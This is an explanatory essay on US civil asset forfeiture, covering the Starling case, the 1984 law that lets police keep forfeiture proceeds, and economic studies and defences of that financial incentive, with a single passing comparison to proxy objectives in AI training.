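# Civil asset forfeiture, its revenue incentive, and its use as an analogy for AI

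## How civil forfeiture works and who keeps the money

Civil asset forfeiture lets the government in the United States take permanent ownership of property it links to crime, without having to convict anyone or even charge the owner. The property is usually cash, though police also take cars and sometimes houses. The government brings the case against the property itself, either in court or before a government agency. Criminal forfeiture is a separate process that requires prosecutors to convict the owner first and then show, in the same case, that the property is connected to the crime.

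Much of the public argument is about who keeps the money. Under federal law and the laws of most states, police and prosecutors keep most or all of the proceeds for their own use. According to the magazine Reason, law enforcement groups call forfeiture a vital tool against drug trafficking and organised crime because it targets the profits. Critics answer that an agency funded partly by seizures has a financial motive to seize property, separate from fighting crime.

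### One case, from seizure to refund

In October 2020, police in Rochester, New York, searched the apartment of Cristal Starling, who ran a food cart. They were investigating her then-boyfriend, whom the courts call K.B., for allegedly selling drugs to undercover officers. According to the federal appeals court's later opinion, *U.S. v. Starling, No. 22-659 (2d Cir. 2023)*, they found $7,500 in a bedroom dresser drawer and $540 in the pocket of a pair of women's jeans, $8,040 in all. With the cash, they found two digital scales, ten strips of Suboxone (a prescription drug for opioid addiction) and mail addressed to K.B. Police allegedly found substantial quantities of drugs at a second residence that they tied to him, but none in hers. Starling said the money was her savings for a food truck.

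The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm that litigates against forfeiture, later represented Starling. In the *Introduction* to the fourth edition of its report *Policing for Profit*, the Institute writes that police found nothing illegal at her apartment. That may well be accurate, since anyone may own a scale and many people have a prescription for Suboxone. But a reader who has only the Institute's version would not know about the scales and the Suboxone, which might lead an officer to connect the cash with drug sales.

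Police arrested K.B. and took the cash along with Starling's two vehicles, which she later got back. They turned the cash over to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which opened an administrative forfeiture, a procedure in which the agency declares the property forfeited, without a judge, unless somebody files a claim in time. Starling filed a claim without a lawyer. By statute, this ended the agency's proceeding and required federal prosecutors to sue in court, which they did in April 2021.

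However, a claim filed with the agency does not carry over to the court, so the owner has to file a second one. The government posted a notice on its forfeiture website for 30 days and sent another to the apartment by FedEx in June 2021, with a deadline of 16 July. FedEx delivered the notice, but Starling said she was on holiday in Las Vegas and never received it. She also said a state prosecutor had told her she could not contest the forfeiture until K.B.'s criminal case was over, though the prosecutor did not recall speaking to her. That advice would have been broadly right for a forfeiture under New York law, but it was wrong for the federal court, where her money now was. The government also made a mistake by allowing only 32 days between notice and deadline, when the rules require at least 35.

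In August the court clerk entered a default, the formal record that nobody had answered the suit, and prosecutors asked for judgment ten days later. About three months after that, Starling wrote to say that K.B. had been acquitted and that she wanted her money back. Prosecutors offered her half, but she refused. The district court found her lateness inexcusable and awarded the government the whole sum before anyone had weighed any evidence about where the money came from.

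The appeals court, the Second Circuit, threw out that judgment on 4 August 2023. The district court had required Starling to show "excusable neglect", a test that penalises mere carelessness. Because she wrote before there was a final judgment, it should have applied the looser test of "good cause", which depends on whether the late party defaulted wilfully, whether the delay harmed the other side and whether the late party has a real defence. All three factors favoured Starling, so the judges sent the case back to let her try to prove that the money was hers.

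The DEA returned Starling's $8,040 on 23 January 2024, as the Institute announced in *Rochester Woman Gets Money Back* (2024). Her lawyers then asked for fees and interest under the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000, which requires the government to pay them when an owner "substantially prevails". The district court refused on 21 July 2025. It ruled that Starling had not prevailed because the government had dropped its suit in a way that left it free to sue again, though the court thought a second suit "extremely unlikely". The Institute said in *Court Rules Rochester Woman Not Entitled to Fees or Interest* (2025) that she would appeal.

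The Second Circuit has since taken the district court's view in the case of another owner, Richard Stuart Ross, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that filed a brief on his side. Ross has petitioned the Supreme Court, and his petition appears in SMU's list of *Petitions and applications docketed on July 21, 2026*. If the rule stands, prosecutors can end any case they expect to lose by returning the money, and the owner will still have to pay the lawyer.

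### A lawsuit against money

The suit over Starling's savings began as *United States of America v. $8,040 United States Currency*. Lawyers call such a case *in rem* because it is brought against a thing rather than a person (*in personam*). Starling was not the defendant, so she had to intervene in the government's lawsuit against her cash. Because the case was civil, she had no right to a lawyer at public expense.

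The standard of proof is also lower. Police can generally seize property on probable cause, a reasonable basis for linking it to a crime. In federal court and in many states, the government must then show that the link is more likely than not to keep the property, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Some states require more demanding "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. This is why K.B.'s acquittal did not end the case against the cash. A jury can have reasonable doubt that a man sold drugs while a civil court, on the same facts, finds it more likely than not that he did.

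Federal law also has an innocent-owner defence, which bars the government from forfeiting an innocent owner's share of the property. The owner must prove her innocence, usually by showing that she did not know about the crime, or that she did what she reasonably could to stop it once she learned of it. Her innocence matters only if the government first shows that the property is probably tied to crime. The Institute for Justice leaves out this first step when it says, on its page about the Starling case, that Starling had to prove her own innocence. If the owner defaults, neither step takes place.

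A case now before the Supreme Court shows how criminal forfeiture differs from civil forfeiture. Kenneth Jouppi, an Alaskan bush pilot, could lose a $95,000 aeroplane because a passenger brought a six-pack of beer on a flight to a village that bans alcohol. Jouppi already had a misdemeanour conviction, and the state sought the plane under its criminal forfeiture laws (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026 the justices agreed to decide, in *Jouppi v. Alaska* (2026), how courts should judge the gravity of an offence when an owner claims that a forfeiture is an unconstitutionally excessive fine. Requiring a conviction protects people whom the state cannot prove guilty, but it doesn't limit how much the state may take from those it convicts or determine who gets the money.

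### How the proceeds came to belong to the police

For much of American history, the government used civil forfeiture mainly against piracy and the evasion of customs and other taxes. The owner of a ship used in these offenses was often abroad, beyond the reach of American courts, so taking the ship was the only remedy available. According to research cited by the Institute for Justice, founding-era officials also very often returned property when an owner could plausibly claim innocence or ignorance.

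The modern system dates from the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984. To increase drug enforcement, Congress let federal agencies keep 100% of the proceeds of their forfeitures. The Act also created equitable sharing, a programme that returns up to 80% of the proceeds to state and local agencies whose seizures end in forfeiture under federal law. The federal government encouraged the states to write similar rewards into their own laws, and most did.

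Starling's $8,040 went to the DEA through this programme. At the full 80%, the Rochester police stood to receive $6,432, and the remaining $1,608 would have gone to a federal forfeiture fund. The transfer also changed which forfeiture rules applied. Under New York law, a forfeiture case tied to a drug prosecution waits until the criminal case is over, so in state court Starling could have cited the acquittal from the start.

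Equitable sharing happens either through a joint investigation, in which local officers and federal agents work together throughout, or through an adoption, in which a federal agency takes over a seizure that local police made alone. Rochester's hand-over fits the description of an adoption, though the Second Circuit never used the word. The Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group that wants states to leave the programme, says adoptions account for about 30% of equitable sharing cases and 15% of the value. Some legislatures have restricted transfers. Alabama forbids adoptions unless the seizure includes more than $10,000 in cash, and Maine allows a transfer only alongside a federal criminal case.

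The Justice Department paid the states about $454 million through equitable sharing in fiscal 2025, according to its *Equitable Sharing Payments Grand Total of Cash and Sale Proceeds*. In *A Large and Lucrative Program*, its chapter on equitable sharing, the Institute calculates that agencies forfeited about 79% of the assets administratively, without a judge, between 2000 and 2023.

### Where things stand

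The fullest count of forfeiture revenue comes from the Institute for Justice, which sues to end civil forfeiture. *Civil Forfeiture Keeps Raking in Billions of Dollars* (2026), its announcement of the fourth edition of *Policing for Profit*, puts the total since 2000 at no less than $82 billion. The federal government took more than $57 billion of that, and state and local governments took almost $25 billion. The total combines civil and criminal forfeitures, so it overstates the civil part. In most recent years, federal revenue has been between $2 billion and $3 billion. The 34 states with data have together taken in about $300 million to $350 million a year.

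The report's chapter *Financial Incentive* gives the share of forfeiture proceeds that the law reserves for law enforcement. The share is between 90% and 100% in 32 states and under federal law, and between 45% and 80% in another 12 states. Maine, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico, North Carolina, Wisconsin and the District of Columbia give police and prosecutors none of the proceeds. These shares also apply to criminal forfeitures, so a state that abolished only civil forfeiture would leave the financial incentive in place.

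Agencies can often spend the money at their own discretion, outside the budget that elected representatives approve. The Institute objects to this on constitutional grounds, because legislatures are supposed to decide what the government buys. It quotes a Missouri police chief who called the funds "pennies from heaven" and said his department used them for things it could not get in the budget. Missouri law gives police none of the proceeds, so the money probably came through equitable sharing.

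Most owners do not contest a forfeiture. In the three states with figures, between 62% and 76% lose by default, and the Justice Department handled 71% of its revenue-producing forfeitures administratively. Judges decided 4% of a large sample of Indiana cases, according to the report's *Executive Summary*. One plausible reason owners don't contest is cost. Half of all cash forfeitures in 24 states are worth less than $1,678, and a lawyer for a simple case costs about $3,300. An owner who hires a lawyer and recovers the median sum, but cannot make the state pay the fees, ends up about $1,600 poorer than if she had not contested the forfeiture.

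Defenders of forfeiture interpret the lack of claims differently. Rod Rosenstein, then the Deputy Attorney General, estimated in 2017 that nobody tries to claim 80% of the Justice Department's seizures, and said this was because the cases are "indisputable". He must be right about some of them, since a courier caught with a trafficker's cash has every reason not to claim it. But an innocent person who has lost $900 also has a reason not to file a claim, so the share of unclaimed seizures doesn't show how many owners were guilty. The Institute for Justice reports a more telling figure about owners who did come forward. Between 1997 and 2015, the department rejected 35% of claims for seized cash on technical grounds. Conviction records don't settle the matter either. The Institute's *There Is Little Evidence Forfeiture Targets Criminals* links only about half of forfeitures in eight states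 to a conviction, but an owner who wasn't convicted isn't necessarily innocent.

In *Recent Reforms and Overall Grades*, the Institute also grades every jurisdiction on its standard of proof, its protection of innocent owners, and the share of proceeds that agencies keep. Maine and New Mexico get an A, Massachusetts gets the only F, and 35 states and the federal government get a D+ or worse. The Institute is an advocate, and states score well by adopting the reforms it campaigns for. The chapter's record of legislation is less a matter of opinion. Since 2020, Maine has abolished civil forfeiture, Arizona has introduced a conviction requirement, and Kansas and Washington have raised the standard of proof, but no state has reduced the financial reward.

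Colorado has changed its law since the report came out. House Bill 26-1250 passed the House 64 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 2, and took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Procedures Related to Civil Asset Forfeiture* (2026), the act tightens the state's conviction requirement and gives owners who cannot afford a lawyer a right to one. Reason called Colorado the second state to create that right. In *Colorado is first state to enact broad RTC in forfeiture cases* (2026), the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel (NCCRC) called it the first with a broad right. In a March 2026 post, the NCCRC had counted seven states that provide counsel in at least some forfeiture matters.

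Colorado uses forfeiture proceeds to pay for these lawyers. After restitution and costs, half of the proceeds still go to the local government that oversees the seizing agency. A quarter, which used to fund law enforcement grants, now goes into a fund for defence counsel, with a cap of $500,000. From the 2027–28 fiscal year, general tax money may not be added to the fund, and if the fund runs out, the contractor need not supply a lawyer. Owners' defence will therefore depend partly on a steady flow of forfeitures.

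In ruling for Starling, the Second Circuit explained the system's behavior this way: "The authorities can pocket what they can seize by forfeit." In a footnote, it recalled the tax farmers of eighteenth-century France, who collected the king's taxes and kept a share. Congress had offered the money in 1984 to get more drug enforcement, which was supposed to reduce crime. Forfeiture income became a proxy, something rewarded or measured in place of the goal it is meant to serve. (AI researchers use the word in the same sense, for the score on which they train a system when they cannot specify directly what they want from it.) A proxy does no harm as long as pursuing it also serves the goal, as when an officer takes a trafficker's profits. The dispute is over what officers do when raising money conflicts with reducing crime, and whether the money has become an end in itself.

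## The case that the money steers the police

Critics object to police funding themselves partly because it may change how police work. Carpenter (2023) argues in *Generating Revenue Through Civil Forfeiture* that an agency that raises its own money answers less to elected officials and voters, and starts to choose its work by how much money it brings in. Carpenter directs strategic research at the Institute for Justice. The institute quotes a Massachusetts district attorney who called law enforcement "very dependent on this drug forfeiture money" for extras that the public budget doesn't cover.

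Carpenter mostly blames the laws, not the officers, who respond to the rewards legislators have set. The Justice Department seems to share some of this worry about incentives. It generally bars local agencies from paying salaries with equitable sharing money, so that the prospect of receiving it "does not influence, or appear to influence, law enforcement decisions". The rule has exceptions, including one for overtime.

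Conservative and liberal Supreme Court justices have made similar remarks. In a concurrence in *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Thomas, wrote that agencies have become "increasingly dependent on the money they raise from civil forfeitures". In a dissent, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, wrote that the money affects which laws police enforce and against whom. She added that it encourages counties to make recovering property so much work that innocent owners give up. Although these are five of the nine justices, remarks in concurrences and dissents are not legally binding.

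In 2018 a federal court struck down Albuquerque's programme for forfeiting vehicles, partly because police and prosecutors could spend what they raised. The court found that this created a "realistic possibility" that the prospect of gain would distort their judgement. That finding did not require proof that the money had changed any decision, so the ruling is good evidence of a conflict of interest but weaker evidence of how officers behave.

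### How a share of the proceeds can move a patrol

In February 2021, a Nevada Highway Patrol officer stopped Stephen Lara, a former Marine, for passing too close to a tanker truck. Lara told the officer that he had his life savings in the car, and the police found nearly $87,000 in a backpack, along with receipts for his bank withdrawals. According to Carpenter, the officers knew they had no evidence of a crime. After some debate, they still took the money to hand over to the DEA, which could have forfeited it and paid the Highway Patrol a share. Lara had to go to court to get it back.

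An example with invented figures shows how an honest department might come to spend its time on stops like this one. Suppose that an hour of work on burglaries produces 2 units of public benefit, while an hour of stopping cars to look for cash produces 1 unit plus $500 in forfeitures. The department would give up $300 of its budget to provide one unit of public benefit.

An hour on burglary is therefore worth $600 to the department. If the department keeps a fraction *k* of the $500, an hour of cash stops is worth 300 + 500*k* dollars, which is more than $600 when *k* is above 0.6.

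| Arrangement | Kept per dollar forfeited | Hour of cash stops | Hour on burglary | Department chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State law, 50% share | 50 cents | $550 | $600 | Burglary |
| Federal law, 80% share | 80 cents | $700 | $600 | Cash stops |
| Federal law, with a budget offset of 30 cents | 50 cents | $550 | $600 | Burglary |

The last row adds a county government that notices the income and cuts the police budget by 30 cents for every dollar seized. The cut cancels the advantage of the federal programme, so the department goes back to policing burglary.

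Nobody in the example is corrupt, and the department may spend the money well. But the public loses a unit of benefit for every hour the department moves to the highway. If cash stops produced more than 2 units an hour, the department would choose them without being paid to, and the reward would do no harm. So whether the money misdirects real departments depends on how much of it they keep after any budget cut, whether they respond to it, and what work they give up.

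### What counties take back

Economists have studied the first two of these questions most closely. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) models the relationship between a county and its police as a repeated game. The police want a larger total budget but dislike the effort of making seizures. Their budget is (1 − *T*)*S* + *X*, where *S* is the value of what they seize, *T* is the fraction of it that the law takes from them, and *X* is what the county gives them. The county cares about policing and everything else it pays for, and it sets *X* after seeing *S*.

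If the county and the police played this game only once, the county would treat seized money as ordinary income and spend little of it on the police. The police would foresee this and have no reason to seize anything. Because the game repeats every year, the county does better to leave them some reward. The model predicts that counties will take back some of the money but not all of it, and more when they are short of funds. It also predicts that police will respond to the share they actually keep, regardless of the share the law assigns them.

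Baicker and Jacobson tested this mainly on data from the 1990s. Their data covered federal seizures in 48 states and seizures under state law in Arizona, California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. For every dollar that police seized through the federal programme, counties cut the next year's police budget by $1.55 in the full sample and $1.31 in the five states. When the economists allowed for separate trends in each state, the cuts were 95 cents and $1.06 respectively, and were no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

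Counties seemed to take back less of the money from state-law seizures, about 25 to 40 cents per dollar, but this estimate is statistically insignificant, with a standard error of more than 80 cents. The true amount could be zero or more than a dollar, so the data don't establish that counties treat state and federal money differently.

The federal result also fits the model badly, because a department that receives 80 cents and then loses a dollar would be better off seizing nothing. County deficits may partly explain this. Baicker and Jacobson found that each $100 of deficit per resident increased the federal offset by roughly 70 cents. Their estimates of what a county with a balanced budget took back ranged from 1 to 39 cents, and none was distinguishable from zero. Full offsetting may therefore be typical of counties in financial trouble, while police elsewhere may keep most of what they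 bring in.

The cause could also run the other way, if police who expect a budget cut seize more to make up for it. The economists tested this using the fact that cities spend more on police in mayoral election years, regardless of crime. In 52 large cities, an extra dollar of police budget reduced federal seizures by about 6 cents, which is too little to explain the offsets. This result is also a problem for the critics, because a department that used forfeiture as a reserve fund would presumably replace more than 6 cents of a lost dollar.

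The police did respond to the reward, however. When the share a state let police keep was 10 percentage points higher, they seized about 19 cents more per resident under state law, compared with an average of $1.14. In states where counties offset little, they seized a further 9 cents. In those states, the same 10-point difference was also associated with about 17 more drug arrests per 100,000 residents, compared with an average of 446 across the whole sample. Drug arrests barely changed in states with heavy offsetting.

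Whether other police work suffered is less clear. In the low-offset states, a higher retention share also went with about 14 more arrests per 100,000 for serious crimes such as robbery and burglary. Drug arrests grew faster, so the balance shifted towards drugs, but these figures don't show the loss of burglary work that the invented example assumes. They also come from comparing states, since no state in the data changed its retention share during the period. A state that lets its police keep more of what they seize may also have a larger drug trade or more police, which could explain the extra arrests.

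*Finders keepers*, the journal version (Baicker and Jacobson, 2007), is more cautious about the offsets, which it describes as "partially undermining" the incentive. It still concludes that police respond to the net reward by making more drug arrests.

### Choosing the more generous law

In the invented example, the department changed its behaviour when it could use federal law instead of state law. *Civil asset forfeiture, equitable sharing, and policing for profit* (Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams, 2011) looked for the same behaviour among real agencies. It compared federal payments to local police with three features of state law: the share of proceeds that police keep, the standard of proof, and whether owners must prove their innocence. Agencies in states with more restrictive laws collected more federal money. *Civil Asset Forfeiture Laws and Equitable Sharing Activity by the Police*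 (Holcomb, Williams and colleagues, 2018) found the same pattern in nearly 600 agencies between 2000 and 2012.

Police would seem to have little reason to do this if their counties took back every federal dollar. Many counties may not, as the estimates for balanced budgets suggest. A chief may also prefer forfeiture money to the same amount from the county because it comes with fewer conditions. Federal rules require agencies to spend shared proceeds on law enforcement, even in states that send their own forfeiture proceeds to schools. Even if a full offset left the department with no more money overall, its chief would control more of the budget.

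Police may also choose federal law for a reason that has little to do with money. It sets a lower standard of proof than some states do, so a department that only wanted to deprive a drug dealer of his cash would have reason to use it. But officials in several states with strict sharing rules told Baicker and Jacobson that police usually preferred the state process. The two studies by Holcomb and his co-authors are good evidence that police choose the more convenient law once they have property to forfeit, but weaker evidence that they seized property they would otherwise have left alone.

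### Deficits, arrests and race

*To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) studies the earlier decision of whom to arrest. Police have more freedom over how many arrests they make for some crimes than for others. The number of homicides limits the number of homicide arrests, but far more people use drugs than police ever arrest, so a department can make more drug arrests whenever it chooses. The paper predicts that police who need money will make more arrests for offences of this kind, especially those that involve cash or cars.

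The economists used records of 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states, from 2002 to 2012. They found that a local budget deficit had a different effect on drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people in states that let police keep a large share of forfeited property than in other states. They found no such difference for drug arrests of white people. Drunk-driving arrests followed the same pattern, while for prostitution arrests the difference appeared in all three groups. Violent-crime arrests showed no clear effect once the economists accounted for drug arrests.

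Makowsky and his co-authors point out that Black drug sellers more often work in open street markets, where police can make arrests with less effort. Police may also expect less trouble from people with little political influence. A department looking for the easiest source of revenue could therefore produce racially unequal arrests without anyone intending it. The researchers don't claim to have measured racial hostility.

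The economists describe their main result as an increase in arrests, but their estimates suggest that deficits went with fewer drug arrests of Black people in states where police couldn't keep the proceeds and with almost no change where they could. The coefficient on the deficit is −1.24 in the first group of states, and a further 1.29 offsets it in the second. This still suggests that the money matters. A deficit leaves a department with fewer resources, and forfeiture income may give it a reason to protect the arrests that bring in money. But the effect on drug arrests of all races together was close to zero. The comparison also depends on only five states where police couldn't keep the proceeds, so any other peculiarity of those states could affect the result.

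Other research also connects forfeiture to tight budgets, including work by the economist Brian Kelly that links it to local unemployment. The Institute for Justice also cites a 2024 study in which agencies forfeited more when their local governments gave larger subsidies to sports stadiums. Stadium subsidies are a useful test because they strain the budget and are unlikely to be a response to drug crime.

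### Evidence of motive

Statistics of this kind can't show what police were thinking, but some researchers have asked them or watched them at work. Holcomb and colleagues describe a 2001 survey by the criminologist John Worrall, in which almost 40% of 770 police managers and executives agreed that civil forfeiture was "necessary as a budget supplement". They also quote a 1994 field study of drug enforcement by Mitchell Miller and Lance Selva, who wrote that the aim of many operations they observed was "profit rather than the incarceration of drug offenders". Their observations are the most direct evidence that money decided which cases police pursued, though fieldwork can't establish how common the practice was.

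In a more recent example, DEA agents searched airport passengers and their luggage for cash. Cushing recounts in *civil asset forfeiture*, a series of posts on Techdirt, that the agency even paid airport security screeners to look out for money. The Inspector General of the Justice Department, which oversees the DEA, criticised the searches in a 2024 report. Cushing, a fierce opponent of forfeiture, considers the constitutional violations the worst of the faults in that report. However, the DEA had closed the programme by the end of January 2025, giving up the income after the criticism became public.

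In Miami, the sheriff has gone further and put a private law firm on commission. Rivero (2026), in *Miami sheriff entered into controversial, lucrative deal with attorney*, reported that Sheriff Rosie Cordero-Stutz hired the firm of Israel Reyes, a friend who had sworn her into office six months earlier. According to Ramos (2026), in *Miami-Dade Sheriff Under Fire for Controversial Contract Benefiting Friend's Law Firm*, the firm receives 30% of the first million dollars it recovers, 25% of the second and 20% of anything above that. If the owner contests the seizure, the firm's share of the first million rises to 35%.

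In August 2025, soon after signing the contract, the sheriff's office seized $45 million from 16 mobile phone businesses, as Reason reported. The seizures were part of an investigation into alleged money laundering by two Chinese nationals, and none of the businesses has faced criminal charges. Most of the money, $42.7 million, belonged to SH Americas, a Samsung distributor. If the firm won all of that as a single recovery, its fee would be about $8.7 million. Reyes identified another $2.6 billion as open to seizure, but the court held that those funds were outside its jurisdiction. The sheriff's income from fines and seizures has risen from $396,000 to $9.6 million a year, according to Ramos.

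The businesses argue that a lawyer with such a stake in the outcome can't prosecute them fairly. A judge refused to disqualify the firm because the sheriff's office makes the final decision in each case, and the businesses have appealed. Cabrera, in *Nuevos documentos revelan detalles de polémico contrato*, reports that the contract requires police approval for transactions. This is a limited safeguard, since the office that gives the approval also gains from the forfeiture. The businesses may turn out to have handled laundered money, which would make them legitimate targets. But the contract bases the firm's fee on the amount recovered, regardless of how dangerous the target is.

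### Small sums and dependent agencies

One reply to the critics is that most departments receive too little forfeiture money for it to control what they do. In the five states Baicker and Jacobson studied, federal and state seizures together came to almost 7% of police budgets. Those states were mostly large and industrialised, with established drug markets, so the figure was probably lower elsewhere. A department that gets most of its money from the county has to keep the county satisfied, and residents who call about a burglary will complain if nobody comes.

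The small average doesn't rule out an effect on particular decisions. Salaries and other fixed costs take up much of a police budget, so 7% could be a large part of what a chief is free to spend. In the invented example, the department compares one hour of work with another, and the size of its total budget doesn't affect the comparison. A modest income could determine where a drug squad parks its cars, even if it doesn't affect how many detectives investigate murders.

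Agencies also vary widely around the average. According to Makowsky and colleagues, fines and forfeitures in 2012 equaled 15% of operating expenses on average, about a third in the top tenth of departments, and more than 90% in the top hundredth. These figures include fines, so they overstate forfeiture's share. But in Refugio, a small Texas town with a highway running through its jurisdiction, forfeitures alone were more than three times the police department's annual budget in 2003, the year after one of its officers seized $2.8 million in a single stop. It is reasonable to say that forfeiture money had captured a department like that one, but the evidence doesn't support saying so of most American police.

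## The case for letting police keep what they seize

Defenders of forfeiture say it attacks the motive for profitable crime. According to the Department of Justice's *Asset Forfeiture Policy Manual 2025*, the federal programme exists to "deter, disrupt, and dismantle criminal enterprises" by taking their tools and proceeds. A drug dealer who hopes to make $100,000, and sees a one-in-five chance of losing it all, would keep $80,000 on average. Some dealers will decide that this isn't worth the risk, even if their chance of going to prison stays the same.

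Much of the published defence comes from Stefan Cassella, who was a federal prosecutor for more than thirty years. He drafted many of the federal forfeiture statutes and now consults for law enforcement agencies, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. In *Forfeiture is Reasonable, and It Works* (1997), Cassella wrote that many criminals fear losing their holiday homes, cars and bank accounts far more than they fear prison.

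### Owners whom prosecutors cannot convict

Prosecutors can't use criminal forfeiture if the offender has died, fled or stayed abroad. It also covers only the convicted person's property. If a pilot is convicted of smuggling cocaine in a plane that belongs to a foreign company, the company keeps the plane and can hire another pilot.

In *The Role of Civil Forfeiture*, Smith and Cassella (2016) debated how much of this power the government needs. David Smith, a lawyer who wants Congress to restrict forfeiture, agreed with Cassella that it is sometimes the only practical way to enforce American law against foreign criminals. Cassella's example was $77 million that thieves took from American aid programmes in Afghanistan and put in foreign bank accounts. Cassella added that forfeiture can be more merciful than prosecution. If a 70-year-old woman buys guns for her son, a convicted felon, the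 government can take the guns without indicting her.

Forfeiture also recovers money for victims of fraud. The Department of Justice's *Asset Forfeiture Program FY 2027 Performance Budget* describes a workers' union in Massachusetts that lost $6.4 million in 2023 to a fraudster who posed as its investment manager by email. Some of the money went towards banks in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Nigeria, but investigators traced part of it to seven American accounts. In March 2025 a court ordered the forfeiture of $5.3 million by default.

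The department says it has returned more than $12 billion to victims since 2000. Of that, $4.3 billion went to 40,930 victims of Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, the largest known, and covered nearly 94% of their losses. Madoff pleaded guilty, but about half of the money came from a civil forfeiture against the estate of Jeffry Picower, an investor who had died. The government could not have taken that half under a rule that required a conviction.

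Cassella also has some evidence that so few people file claims mainly for reasons other than innocent owners being deterred. The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 put the burden of proof on the government, extended the innocent-owner defence and removed a bond that owners had to post. If unfair rules had been deterring innocent owners, more of them should have come forward after the Act, but he says the proportion of contested cases hardly changed. However, the Act left most owners to pay their own lawyers, which may have been the larger obstacle.

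These are good arguments for forfeiture, and some support civil forfeiture in particular, but none requires the police to keep the money. A court could take a dead fraudster's assets, repay the victims and send anything left over to the Treasury.

The Department of Justice defends letting agencies keep forfeiture proceeds. It says that before 1984, agencies knew forfeiture could damage criminal groups but were reluctant to spend their own budgets on it, because a successful seizure brought storage and legal costs. The federal fund now covers those costs. It also pays for overtime and ballistic shields for local officers on federal task forces, and about 6,000 state and local agencies take part in equitable sharing. But reimbursing agencies for their costs would be enough to remove their financial reason to avoid forfeiture. To justify letting them keep more, defenders need to show that the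 profit produces better policing.

### Paying enforcers by results

In 1974 the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued that paying enforcers the fines they bring in could make them both more honest and more diligent. An officer on a fixed salary gains nothing by catching an offender and may gain a lot by taking a bribe. A trafficker facing a $50,000 penalty would pay up to that amount to escape it, and a salaried officer might accept $5,000. If the officer kept the penalty himself, he would have no reason to accept less than the full $50,000.

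William Landes and Richard Posner published an objection the next year. If an offence does $1,000 of harm, the state can deter it with a $1,000 fine that every offender pays, or with a $10,000 fine that one offender in ten pays. The average penalty is the same, but the second policy is cheaper because it needs fewer police. If enforcers keep the fine, though, they will pursue any offender they can catch for less than $10,000, so they will catch more than one in ten. The public then pays for more enforcement than it wanted, and the average penalty is higher than the harm.

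Landes and Posner had competing private enforcers in mind. A police department can't grow as freely, so if it enforces one law too much, it will tend to enforce another too little. Forfeiture also ties the reward to how much the suspect owns, which may be much more or less than the harm done. And the police lose little when they make mistakes. Kelly (2021) points out that a seizing agency generally faces no penalty when an owner wins property back, and that any legal fees may come out of the general treasury.

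Cassella sees nothing wrong with the incentive as long as owners get due process. But due process offers less protection when so many cases end without a judge. He also says that federal agencies don't keep what they seize, because the money goes into a common fund and an agency's allocation doesn't depend on its own seizures. If the incentive for local police proved too strong, he would accept a similar pool for them, or limits on federal adoption of their seizures. A pool would keep the money in policing while removing most of a department's reason to favor stops that might yield cash over burglary investigations. It would also give up most of the benefit that Becker and Stigler hoped for.

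### Drift or design

Defenders of forfeiture, as Kelly summarises their view, argue that legislators intended the law to draw police away from other crimes and towards drugs. Critics treat that shift as a sign that money has displaced the law's purpose.

Police and prosecutors defend the reward on the same grounds. When Hawaii considered abolishing it in 2019, a prosecutor's office warned that agencies would probably be "choosing to spend precious human resources on other matters". Nationally, Smith says, police lobbies forced the sponsors of a 2016 reform bill to drop a clause that would have ended equitable sharing. With its warning, the Hawaii office conceded the critics' claim that money affects which cases police pursue. The two sides still disagree about whether police are doing the work that the legislators meant the money to encourage.

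A rise in drug arrests can't settle this, because both sides predict it. Better evidence would come from cases where raising money and controlling drugs require different actions. A trafficker's car may carry drugs into a city and cash out of it. Officers who want to keep drugs off the street should stop the car on its way in, while a department that needs money would collect more by waiting for the return trip. If departments moved their patrols to the outbound lanes when they gained a larger share of the cash, they would have drifted from controlling drugs toward raising money.

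Makowsky and colleagues found that local deficits affect drug enforcement. If forfeiture income only protected drug arrests from budget cuts, a defender could call that a sensible use of a separate source of funds, even though Congress didn't want drug enforcement to depend on a city's finances.

The evidence suggests that the shift in policing towards drugs was mostly intended, although that doesn't excuse seizures like Stephen Lara's. Smith accepts that Congress meant to create an incentive, but argues that it became too strong once agencies learned how much money they could raise. But if drug use and crime didn't fall, police could have done what the law rewarded without achieving its purpose.

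### Whether crime fell after 1984

The best evidence for the defence comes from *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2017), which relies on the fact that equitable sharing changed the reward much more in some states than in others. State law already let police in Texas, Florida and Georgia keep everything they seized, so the federal offer added little. Police in California, Illinois and New York had kept nothing, and could now receive up to 90% (the federal government later cut the maximum to 80%). If crime fell further in the second group, the reward might be the reason, because national trends that affected both groups equally would cancel out.

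The economists followed 591 counties with more than 50,000 residents from 1977 to 1992, in the 38 states whose laws clearly specified the police's share. They counted a county as fully exposed to the new reward if its police had kept nothing before the Act, and as unexposed if they had kept everything. After the Act, full exposure was associated with 2,691 fewer reported crimes a year, about 17% of the average. Nearly all the drop was in burglary and larceny. Violent crime didn't change measurably, which makes some sense if people who steal for money respond more to financial risk.

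The arrest analysis covers 187 city police agencies. Drug arrests rose by about 37% between 1988 and 1992, while total arrests for violent and property crimes showed no clear change. The table gives the estimated effect of full exposure in selected years, as a percentage of each sample's average.

| Year | Reported crime | Drug arrests |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | −10% | −4% (not significant) |
| 1986 | −16% | −10% (not significant) |
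| 1987 | −20% | +22% (not significant) |
| 1988 | −19% | +20% |
| 1990 | −17% | +41% |
| 1992 | −9% (weakly significant) | +49% |

The timing casts doubt on the view that the reward reduced crime. President Reagan signed the Act in October 1984, so thieves would have had to respond within weeks to a change in how the government divided forfeited money. Police don't seem to have made more drug arrests until about three years later, and as those arrests increased, the reduction in crime shrank. Kantor and colleagues suggest that departments needed time to set up drug squads, and that criminals overestimated the risk of forfeiture at first. This is possible, but it means that the threat of forfeiture deterred the most crime before police had done much to carry it out.

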